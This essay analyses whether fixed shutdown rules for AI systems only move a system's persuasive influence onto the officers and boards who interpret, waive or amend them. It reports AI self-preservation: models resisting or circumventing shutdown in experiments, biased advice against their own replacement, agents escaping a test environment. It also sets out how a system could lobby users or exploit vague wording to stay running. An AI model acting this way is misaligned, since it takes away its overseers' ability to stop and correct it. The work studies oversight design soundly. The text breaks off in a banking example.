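# Persuasion aimed at the rules for shutting down an AI system

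## Shutdown decisions and rules fixed in advance

A shutdown condition is a rule, adopted in advance, under which certain findings about an AI system require the people who run it to switch it off. The finding or measurement that the rule names is its trigger, and the AI system to which the rule applies is the reviewed system. Some proposals for keeping AI under human control rely on such rules because people who wait until the day to decide about a shutdown may hear arguments against it from the system itself, and those arguments may change their minds whether or not they are sound. A rule adopted months earlier seems to avoid this problem. The objection is that people still have to interpret the rule and can usually amend it or grant exceptions, and a persuasive system could try to influence them.

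### The shutdown problem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) presents the underlying difficulty as the task of designing an artificial agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the third requirement the task would be easy, since an inert machine interferes with nothing. Thornley includes it because developers may prefer to build useful but unsafe agents if the only safe ones they can build are useless.

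Some systems pose no difficulty. MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, does not know that people could switch it off and has no way of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. The trouble starts with an agent that knows about the button, has a goal and can interfere, because many goals are easier to reach for an agent that is still running. (When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" something, the word is shorthand for behaving as if it did.)

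Thornley proves three theorems about such agents. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these two preferences. And the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. The theorems hold only for agents that meet certain conditions, for instance that their preference between two options stays the same when a third becomes available, so they do not prove that every useful system will resist shutdown. But anyone who wants to be sure that a useful system won't resist has to build one that violates one of the conditions.

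In Thornley's model, an agent that leaves the shutdown button alone expects it to be pressed with some probability *g*. If the agent tries to prevent the pressing, the probability falls to a smaller number *f*. Cutting a wire would do this, but so would a conversation. Suppose a system that schedules hospital operations estimates that its overseers will switch it off with probability 0.6, and that a well-chosen message about the patients who depend on it would lower this to 0.2. The button would still work after the message, but the overseers would be less likely to press it. Thornley accordingly lists promises and threats alongside disabling the off-switch, copying oneself to a new server and blocking access to the power source. Experiments on AI persuasion are needed to show how often a real system could change its overseers' minds, but successful persuasion of this kind would belong on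 the list.

A lower probability of pressing the shutdown button doesn't by itself show that a system is resisting shutdown, because a system that does its job well also makes its overseers less likely to switch it off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) counts avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user as resistance, but not avoiding it by satisfying the user. Whether an action counts as manipulating or satisfying the user depends partly on what people prefer, which Thornley gives as one reason it is hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

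Suppose reviewers discover that the hospital system has been hiding its mistakes. In Thornley's terms, it is satisfaction if the system stops hiding them and corrects the schedule, which gives its overseers less reason to press the button, and manipulation if it plays on their fear of a lawsuit until they stop thinking about the hidden mistakes. These two categories do not settle the case where the system truthfully points out that one of the supposed concealments was a fault in the logging software. Overseers would want to know this, but a manipulative system would also offer what looks like a helpful correction, and they would have to tell the two apart while already listening to the system.

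Thornley's own remedy, proposed in the 2025 paper, is to train agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run of operation, so that they would give up nothing to delay a shutdown. That remedy changes the agent itself, whereas a shutdown condition works from outside. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, argues that where nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, the law has to rely on external layers that do not need the agent's cooperation. Perez regards this as a present concern. In July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate, escaped from the test environment onto the internet and tried to get around the program that was scoring their work. The agents bypassed technical controls, and persuasion plays no part in Perez's account.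 But Perez's general lesson, that stopping a system is an institutional practice and a button is only one part of it, also applies to persuasion. Somebody has to decide who may order the stop, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

### Discretion and precommitment

Discretion means deciding each case on its merits when it comes up, without a binding rule. Perez describes a dispute from June 2026 that was handled this way. Three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and its restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was not based on a dedicated AI law, and the two sides disagreed about what evidence should justify such a step. The government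 pointed to a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. Access was back worldwide by July 1, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. The company made these arguments, not its model, but under discretion any party with a good enough argument can affect the result.

The alternative is precommitment, which means binding a future decision now so that later arguments or pressure cannot change it. In the standard example, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Moore (2023) explains in *Requiem for a Concept* that Ulysses might reasonably stand by his earlier choice because he knew he was better able to decide before the singing began. Overseers who draft a shutdown condition before the system under review has given any trouble are in a similar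 position. They know less about the particular case than they will later, but nobody is trying to persuade them yet.

Unlike the ropes, which held Ulysses whether or not he agreed, a written rule holds only if the people who apply it treat it as binding.

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer starts from the fact that every rule generalises. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on the idea that only responsible people should drive, yet some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and some forty-year-olds are not. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, distinguishes two attitudes to such cases. Someone who treats the rule as a rule of thumb will drop it whenever its purpose favours a different decision. Someone who treats it as a rule proper will follow it even then, because the generalisation has become "entrenched" and counts as a reason in its own right. Schauer also describes a position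 between these, in which the decider makes the best decision each time but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. This position is weak against a persuasive system, which can leave the rule unchallenged and only has to convince the decider that sticking to it has little value on this occasion.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a more exact account of what it is to be bound. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999), he describes a rule as both a reason to do the required act and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some of the competing reasons. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, sets out Raz's example of a soldier who receives an order that seems unjustified on the merits. The order is a reason for the soldier not to act on the result of weighing the merits, rather than one more consideration to weigh, however heavy.

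If a shutdown condition were merely a strong reason to switch the system off, a system with enough arguments could eventually outweigh it. But if the condition excludes those arguments, they are not weighed at all, however strong they are. An excluded reason can still be a good one. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) discusses a parent who has promised to choose a school in the child's interest alone. If the best school is far away and expensive, the fees and the long journey remain real burdens that the parent will go on feeling, but they should not guide the choice. Similarly, an overseer can follow a shutdown condition without believing that the system's arguments are false, and can accept, for example, that the hospital may lose a week of operations.

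On Raz's modest account of exclusionary reasons, as Perry reports it, a person under authority may still form a judgment about what would be best and must only refrain from acting on it. Applied to a shutdown, this would let an overseer listen to the reviewed system for an hour, become convinced that it should stay on, and then switch it off regardless, which some people could do. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, finds a stronger idea in what Raz writes about decisions. Someone who has really decided has a reason not to reopen the question, and so to decline to listen when other people suggest new arguments. Moore, who criticises Raz for keeping only the modest version, describes a related sense in which a person may have reason to stop deliberating altogether, for example because they expect to be in no state to do it well. A rule against persuasion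 needs one of these stronger versions, because listening may change the overseer's mind, and an overseer who has been persuaded can't be relied on to act against their new view.

Even the stronger versions have a limit, because exclusionary reasons rule out only some considerations. A shutdown condition can exclude losses from the outage, the system's promises to do better, and complaints that the rule is too strict, but it cannot sensibly exclude evidence that the trigger never occurred, because the rule applies only if it did.

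### The example rule

A concrete rule makes it easier to see where people come in:

> If, within 30 days, reviewers confirm three or more cases of the system hiding errors from its operators, the company must switch the system off within 24 hours and keep it off until an outside review ends. A safety officer interprets this rule and may grant emergency exceptions. A five-member board may amend it by simple majority.

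The rule is invented and goes further than real ones. According to Perez, no framework from a developer of the most advanced models provides for halting a model that is already running. Of forty governance instruments Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. The example at least covers the main points: what evidence is enough, how fast the company must act, and what has to happen before the system restarts.

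A rule that shuts a system down after three concealed errors will sometimes give the wrong answer. Three concealed typing errors would switch off a valuable system, while two concealed errors that injured patients would leave a dangerous one running. Schauer's defence of rules accepts this. It compares the mistakes people make by following a rule with the mistakes they would make if they were free to depart from it whenever it looked wrong. A procedure that yields six mistakes in a thousand decisions is better than one that yields ten, even though each of the six looks avoidable at the time. Schauer argues that a decision-maker can reasonably give up the power to recalculate because she fears underestimating how likely she is to be wrong. A persuasive system strengthens this argument, because it adds to the mistakes people make when they are free to depart from the rule. But the argument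 assumes that the system cannot also add to the mistakes they make under the rule, and whether that is true depends on who controls the rule.

Suppose that, when the rule calls for shutdown, the safety officer sincerely believes that switching the system off would be a disaster. It may be rational for the officer to act on that belief, and equally rational for the rule's designers to have done what they could to prevent it, because they expected such beliefs to be mistaken more often than not. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority. Designers therefore cannot count on the officer to agree with the rule when it matters most, and they have to decide beforehand how much discretion to give the officer.

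In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) defends rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers. A police officer who enforces a speed limit may determine how fast a car was going, but may not decide what speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers to let off. The example rule also involves these three "rule powers" of finding the facts, setting the rule and granting exceptions, and people at the company hold all of them.

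The safety officer decides what the rule's words mean and whether the facts meet them, which leaves much more room for judgment than reading a speed gun does. Reviewers report their findings, but the officer decides whether a vague entry in an error log counts as "concealing" and whether two omissions on the same afternoon are one case or two.

The officer can also grant exceptions, which means deciding that the rule applies but that the company will not enforce it this time. This doesn't require any doubt about the facts. Even after three confirmed cases, the officer may leave the system on because they accept that there is an emergency.

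The board can amend the rule itself, for example by raising the threshold from three cases to five or extending the 24 hours to a month. An amendment needs the votes of three of the board's five members, and nothing in the rule prevents them from voting while the system under review is still running.

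## The argument that fixed rules move persuasion to the people who control the rules

When a shutdown condition works as its authors intended, a system gains little by arguing with the staff who carry out the shutdown, since they no longer have a decision to make. The safety officer and the board still do. The displacement argument concludes from this that a shutdown condition moves a persuasive system's influence from the shutdown decision to the powers to interpret the rule, grant exceptions to it and amend it. It rests on five premises:

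1. Some AI systems will act to avoid shutdown.
2. They can persuade the people whose decisions matter.
3. People keep the powers to interpret a shutdown condition, grant exceptions to it and amend it.
4. Using one of these powers can have the same effect as cancelling the shutdown.
5. The system can reach the people who hold them, directly or through its users.

All five conditions must hold for the same system at the same time. A system that resists shutdown but argues badly poses no threat of this kind, and neither does a skilled persuader that is indifferent to being shut down.

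### Some systems will act to avoid shutdown

Researchers usually test this by telling a system to stop in the middle of a task and recording what it does. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions and gave each model a tool for checking that the request came from its operator. The seven models nearly always stopped across 63,000 tests. They refused, delayed or carried on in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in sessions replayed from real developers' work. The worst result was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never went above 0.3 per cent. Some models carried on even after the tool had confirmed the operator's signature, citing unfinished work. Without the tool, the rates mostly rose, to 23 per cent for Fable 5 on one set of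 tasks. However, a model that ignores an unsigned order to stop may only be guarding against an impostor.

Low rates of this kind provide little reassurance here, because they cover only shutdown requests that someone has already made. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, studied behaviour closer to the conduct in question. They gave 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a better-scoring replacement, and asked whether to make the switch. Each model answered once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the replacement, with identical scores. In over 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios, more than half of the models advised against the switch as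 the system in use but for it as the replacement. They cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they were the system in use, but dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. These reversals were most common when the replacement was less than two percentage points better and the choice was open to argument.

The models may have been arguing the side the prompt gave them, as a barrister would. This hardly matters for the displacement argument, because the overseers hear the same invented costs either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, showed the bias in only 3.5 per cent of scenarios.

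In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people have made too much of such findings. He examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch them off. The three most capable models got round the script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When told to comply with shutdown, two of them did so 2 per cent of the time or less, but Grok 4 still did so 72 per cent of the time. Thorstad replies that nothing harmful was at stake, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen.

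Thorstad also objects on theoretical grounds that arguments that agents will resist shutdown tend to overlook that a shutdown request is evidence that the people in charge think something is going badly wrong. An agent that cares about the outcome should then become more willing to stop. A confirmed trigger could have the same effect, since three concealed errors are evidence that the hospital system is doing harm. This helps only if the system cares about the right things and believes the evidence. A system convinced that the reviewers had misread the logs would not see their report as a warning, and would believe it had an honest reason to argue.

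Thorstad argues against a much larger claim, that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad does not dispute that some current systems resist in some situations. The displacement argument requires little more than that. It requires only a system that argues for staying on when the rule says it should go off, even in a case as ordinary as scheduling hospital shifts.

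### They can persuade the people whose decisions matter

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

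The study compared AI models with skilled human persuaders as well as ordinary online workers. The AI models moved participants by about 13 points. The online workers moved them by 4.7 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers by 7.2, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

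In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 per cent.

How the models did it matters for anyone who has to judge a system's account of its own errors. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how far people moved, and the AI models made about 37 per conversation. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether they felt that their partner had made things up. (The models lost their lead over the debaters when the researchers held them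 to human speed and length, and most of the effect had faded months later.)

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a safety officer or a board. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and that little depended on what they decided. The participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, whereas the officer would know that, as well as which machine it was and what it stood to lose. The AI models' lead over humans was smaller among people who already knew the issue well. An officer who firmly favoured the shutdown could also shift by 13 points and still order it. One who was torn might not, and a decision to switch off a hospital's scheduling system could easily leave an officer torn.

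Other differences point the opposite way. The participants had 15 minutes with a stranger, but the officer may have worked with the system for a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who interact with AI systems for longer and in more personal ways tend to find their output more persuasive. An online essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, compares the AI to an adviser rather than a salesman, one that has been right so often that relying on it is in the official's own interest. A false claim from such an adviser looks like all the true ones, and human staff who use the same system back it up. The essay supports this with a story, not data, about a politician whose AI falsely accuses a longtime human adviser of disloyalty, and it deliberately assumes a system that is trying hard to deceive. But it describes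 a kind of trust that a short experiment with strangers cannot produce.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, asked eight experts how well AI persuasion would work on staff at AI companies and got widely differing answers. This disagreement seems reasonable for now, because the experiments make it likely that an AI system can change an official's view but don't show how often that would be enough to change what the official does.

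### People keep the powers over the rule

Designers could try to take people out of the process, for example with a program that counts the cases reviewers confirm and cuts the power at the third without an officer's involvement. Reviewers would still have to decide what to confirm, and somebody would have to maintain the program. The company could also abolish emergency exceptions, but then the hospital system would go off even if the third case came in on the morning of a train crash. Most designers would probably rather keep the exception and accept the risk of misuse. The board could vote to give up its power to amend the rules, but the directors would have to keep honouring that vote, and a later board might not.

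Economists ran into the same difficulty with central banks. A government may be tempted to let inflation rise to reduce unemployment for a while. People learn to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation but no more jobs than before. One proposed remedy was to hand monetary policy to an independent central bank under a contract that penalises the bank's head for inflation. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that this merely relocates the problem, because the government has to enforce the contract and is just as tempted not to. A company that writes a shutdown condition for its own product and then decides whether to enforce it is in much the same position.

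McCallum's paper also contains a reason not to draw too much from the comparison. The other fallacy it describes is the belief that a central bank with full discretion must give in to temptation. McCallum thought the bank could see that giving in is self-defeating and decline. Overseers with full discretion might likewise refuse to be persuaded by a system, in which case a rule would have less influence to displace. One can also reply to McCallum that moving the problem may shrink it, since tearing up a contract with a central bank takes longer and attracts more notice than quietly loosening policy.

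So the premise is true to a degree. Designers can narrow the three powers if they accept some bad shutdowns, but I know of no way to write a rule that nobody has to apply.

### Using one of the powers can cancel the shutdown

Suppose reviewers report three cases against the hospital system. The safety officer could count two omissions as one case or grant an exception, or the board could meet that evening and raise the threshold. Any of these would keep the system running the next day, just as cancelling the shutdown order would.

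The premise is only that the powers to interpret the rule, grant exceptions and amend it can have the same effect as cancelling a shutdown, and the example rule does nothing to prevent this. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that using these powers differs from cancellation. The two omissions may have had a single cause, in which case the officer has applied the rule correctly. An exception can last only three days, and the board can word an amendment so that it covers later findings and leaves the present shutdown in place. Good drafting can make these differences more common.

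Partial successes also help the system. If the board extends the 24 hours to a month, the company will still have to switch the system off, but the system will have a month to persuade the officer. The 30-day limit creates a similar opportunity, because if a reviewer takes an extra two weeks to confirm the third case, the first may fall outside the 30 days.

### The system can reach the people who hold the powers

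A company could prevent the reviewed system from communicating with the officer and the board. This would be sensible, though awkward where the officer relies on the system's own logs to judge what it did. The system could also still try to persuade its users. The hospital system talks to ward managers every day, and it could tell each of them what would happen to their ward if the system were shut down. The managers would then write to the officer in good faith and in their own words.

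The closest real case is OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI withdrew it and replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users protested. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman announced that paying users could keep it (Fortune, 2026), and he later promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat). OpenAI (2026) explained afterwards that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

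Some of the people who protested GPT-4o's retirement had grown fond of it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found that 402 showed the kind of attachment people form with a companion. Other users complained that they had built their work around the model, or that nobody had given them a choice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to its users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem.

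The case shows that users can quickly change a company's decision to withdraw a model. OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o within days because customers objected, although it retired the model anyway about six months later. The case is not evidence that an AI system persuaded anyone to spare it. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to make way for a newer product, so no safety rule or trigger was involved, and none of these accounts describes the model as campaigning for itself. In Thornley's terms, it looks more like satisfying users than manipulating them, although the difference was slight. Wu recounts that OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o that April because it made the model too flattering.

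### How much influence survives the move

The five premises support only the conclusion that the rule redirects the system's influence to other people, and that this influence may shrink or grow as a result. They don't show that the system has the same chance of escaping shutdown under the rule as it had when its overseers decided freely. That would depend on how persuadable the officer and the board are compared with overseers who have full discretion, which the premises don't establish.

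There are good reasons to expect fixed rules to reduce persuasion somewhat. Changing a rule is slower than making a single decision, at least where a board has to meet and vote. It is often more public, because it leaves a written text that regulators or journalists may ask about. It also binds future cases. An officer who counts two omissions as one has to apply the same reading when the next system comes up for review, and a director who votes for a threshold of five also sets it for systems they may trust much less than this one. The questions are narrower, too. Almost any argument could bear on whether the hospital would be better off with the system on, but far fewer bear on whether two omissions were one case.

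But the same features can help the system. People watch a shutdown, while few read a revised definition of "concealing", particularly if the company never publishes it. A change to the rule also applies to future cases, so a system that obtains one has protected itself for as long as the change lasts. Migliarini and colleagues found that their models argued for themselves most often where the facts left room for interpretation, and the officer's questions leave that kind of room.

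Criminal justice has had a similar argument for decades, and researchers there have measured the result. Several American jurisdictions adopted sentencing guidelines to limit how far judges could vary sentences for the same crime. Alschuler (1978), in *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power*, had warned that fixed sentences would transfer the judges' discretion to prosecutors, who choose the charge and would in effect choose the sentence. Criminologists call this the hydraulic displacement of discretion, comparing discretion to a liquid that moves elsewhere when squeezed.

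The evidence is mixed. *A Tale of Three Cities* (Nagel and Schulhofer, 1992) studied charging and plea bargaining under the federal sentencing guidelines and found that the parties had got around the guidelines in a substantial minority of cases that ended in guilty pleas. *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices Under Determinate Sentencing* (Miethe, 1987) compared cases from before and after Minnesota introduced its guidelines and found that prosecutors' practices had changed little. So discretion did move in some places, but it does not move automatically. Where prosecutors had no particular wish to use more of it, they seem to have gone on much as before.

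This should reassure the designers of shutdown conditions less than it seems to. Nobody in Minnesota was going from office to office looking for a prosecutor who would do what the judge no longer could. A system under review that wanted to avoid shutdown might search in the same way, so we should expect more displacement than in a courthouse where everyone follows old habits.

A small calculation makes the difference between the two conclusions concrete. Call each decision that could keep the system running a channel, and let *p* be the chance that the system gets its way through that channel. If the channels are independent, the chance that it gets its way through at least one of them is

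1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The system's chance of succeeding in at least one channel is one minus the product of its chances of failing in each. The numbers below are invented, and they all assume that the system is trying to persuade people.

| Channel | Discretion alone | Example rule | Rule with better-protected powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown decision | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
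| Interpretation | – | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Exception | – | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Amendment | – | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| At least one | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The rule almost closes the original channel, leaving a 0.02 chance that staff ignore it outright. But the three other channels bring the total back up to 0.26, only four percentage points lower than without the rule. Halving the system's chances of persuading the officer and the board lowers the total by another eleven points. If these numbers were roughly right, a company that only wrote a shutdown condition would have done the less useful part of the job.

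With other numbers, the rule would be worse than discretion. If the chance of an exception were 0.20 instead of 0.12, perhaps because emergencies are easy to allege and the officer is tired of refusing, the total would be 0.33, compared with 0.30 under discretion. The strong conclusion would be true only if the total were exactly 0.30, and there is no reason to expect that.

The weakest assumption is that the channels are independent. In the example rule, one officer both interprets the rule and grants exceptions, so a system that persuades the officer probably succeeds through both channels at once. Successes then overlap and the total falls, in the extreme case to 0.12, the largest single chance in the column. But an officer who has just refused to reinterpret the rule may feel obliged to offer an exception instead, which would reduce the overlap and raise the total. If successes never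 overlapped, the total would be the sum of the four chances, 0.29. With these numbers, the rule does better than discretion however the channels are related, though possibly by only one percentage point.

The calculation also understates how much an amendment would help the system, because it covers only one shutdown. An exception prevents one shutdown, while a threshold of five stays in force until the board changes it back. If the old rule would have required four shutdowns in that time, a successful amendment prevents up to four. One attempt at an amendment would then prevent up to 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 shutdowns on average, compared with 0.12 for one attempt at an exception. A system that looked far enough ahead would have reason to try to persuade the board, even though the officer is more than twice as likely to agree.

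## Interpretation: deciding whether the condition has been met

Even if a company allowed no exceptions or amendments to its shutdown rule, somebody would still have to decide whether the condition had been met. This power to interpret the rule is less visible than the power to grant exceptions or make amendments. An officer who grants an exception admits that the rule applied, and an amendment changes the written rule. But an officer who finds only two cases, too few to trigger the rule, has on paper simply followed it.

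In the example rule, the officer may have to interpret the words, the facts, and which system the rule covers.

### Words, facts and systems

Suppose that a fault in the software that writes the hospital system's daily error summary drops two entries one Tuesday, a double-booked operating theatre and a nurse rostered on two wards at once. Reviewers have already confirmed one case that month, so the shutdown condition is met if Tuesday adds two cases but not if it adds one. "Case" could mean each hidden error, each occasion or each underlying cause, and an officer might also doubt whether a software fault "hides" anything. Counting by cause fits the fact that one bug is one thing to fix, but it would also record only one case against a system that hid fifty errors for the same reason, say because it had learned that operators interrupt its work when they see errors. The rule would then never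 stop the system it was most needed for. If every hidden error counted, one harmless bug could produce three cases in an hour. A system that wanted to stay on would only have to argue for counting by cause, which is a reasonable position.

The facts are just as hard to establish. The rule counts cases that reviewers "confirm", but its drafters did not settle how many reviewers must agree or how sure they must be. If two reviewers think the system deliberately left out a cancelled operation and a third thinks a clerk deleted the entry, someone has to decide whether that is a confirmation. Much of the evidence will also come from the system's own logs and its answers to reviewers' questions, so the system can influence the finding before the officer reads it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, recommends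 that once AI can automate AI research, developers examine whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own.

It may also be unclear which system the rule covers. Suppose the company retrains the hospital system on day 20, after two confirmed cases, and reviewers confirm a third on day 25. If the retrained version counts as a new system, it has only one confirmed case. A company that retrained every three weeks for ordinary reasons would then rarely reach three, even if nobody meant to evade the rule. If the retrained version counts as the same system, its total includes cases caused by faults the company may already have repaired. Drafters could apply the rule to whatever system schedules the hospital's operations, however often the company retrains it, but then a replacement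 bought from another firm would start with two cases against it.

### Why careful wording cannot settle everything

Drafters could answer each of these questions in the text, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that some doubt would remain however many they answered. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it's unclear whether the word covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car, so whoever applies the rule has to choose. Hart calls this "open texture". General words work because people agree about the familiar cases, but that agreement breaks down in borderline cases. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they also have to be written in general words. If the company defines two omissions with the same cause as one case,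 people can still argue about what counts as the same cause.

Hart traces the difficulty to two handicaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. The park's lawmakers chose quiet over cars, but they never chose between quiet and children with toy cars. The drafters of the example rule preferred a shutdown to a system that deceives its operators. But they may never have asked whether they would give up the hospital's scheduling because a ward manager asked for shorter reports and the system then left errors out of them. The officer who meets that case has to make a choice the drafters never made. Because the rule's purpose is unsettled on this point, a persuasive system can argue about what it should be, without having to talk the officer out of it.

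Courts disagree in this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) recounts the English case *Garner v Burr* (1951), which arose under a law against using a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one, because Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. All the judges knew what "vehicle" means, and there is no reason to think either court was trying to depart from the law's wording. It would be just as hard to show that an officer who read "case" narrowly had misread the rule.

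Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about how far the doubt reaches in a 1958 debate, which is the subject of *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008). Hart thought that a rule's words have a core of clear applications and a fringe of uncertain ones. Fuller replied that the words alone never settle any case, and his counterexample was a military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial. If Fuller is right, even three blatant concealments do not require a shutdown until someone has asked what the rule is for, and a system could reopen every case. The displacement argument works even on Hart's more modest view, because doubtful cases are enough to give a persuasive system an opening, and the system would also have a reason to make clear cases look doubtful.

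Hart's account also helps with choosing triggers. Hart thinks rules work best for events so important that few surrounding circumstances would change our judgment of them, such as killing. Hiding an error is a poor trigger because our judgment depends on which error the system hid and why. A system copying itself to a server outside the company's control comes closer to being such an event. Triggers of this kind leave the officer less to interpret, but the rule will miss slower and vaguer kinds of trouble.

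### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, whose content is worked out when somebody applies them. "Three cases in 30 days" is a rule, and "switch the system off if operators can no longer trust it" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to settle the details beforehand. Standards usually take more work to apply, because the people who act under them, and later the adjudicator, have to settle those details. People are also more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out how it applies to what they plan to do.

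A precise shutdown condition seems worth drafting when the system is persuasive, although these costs alone appear to favor a standard. A company pays to draft a rule once and recovers the expense each time it applies the rule, which for a shutdown condition may be once in several years or never. But under a standard, the officer decides what "hiding" means while the system under review is running and can join the discussion, which is what precommitment is meant to prevent.

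Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The example rule is simple, and its content is set in advance. The company could instead write a detailed rule in advance, one that weights cases by the harm they did and defines bugs and deliberate omissions separately. Such a rule would lead to fewer foolish shutdowns, but each definition adds another phrase to argue about.

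Anthropic has moved the other way, towards standards. In October 2024 it stopped relying on preset tests to tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, and began to require an argument that the model was still far enough from that level. The company said that preset tests might miss new risks or trigger a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Hart had described the same problem with freezing the meaning of a rule, which settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

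### IndyMac in 2008

A banking case shows how an interpreter can keep a trigger from applying without changing its text. American regulators classify banks partly by the ratio of their capital to their risk-weighted assets. A bank whose ratio falls below 10 per cent is no longer "well capitalized" and needs a waiver from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to accept brokered deposits, which are savers' money placed through middlemen. IndyMac, a Californian savings bank and mortgage lender, relied more and more on such deposits after the market for its loans collapsed. They grew from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008, according to *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009), an audit by the US Treasury's Office of Inspector General.

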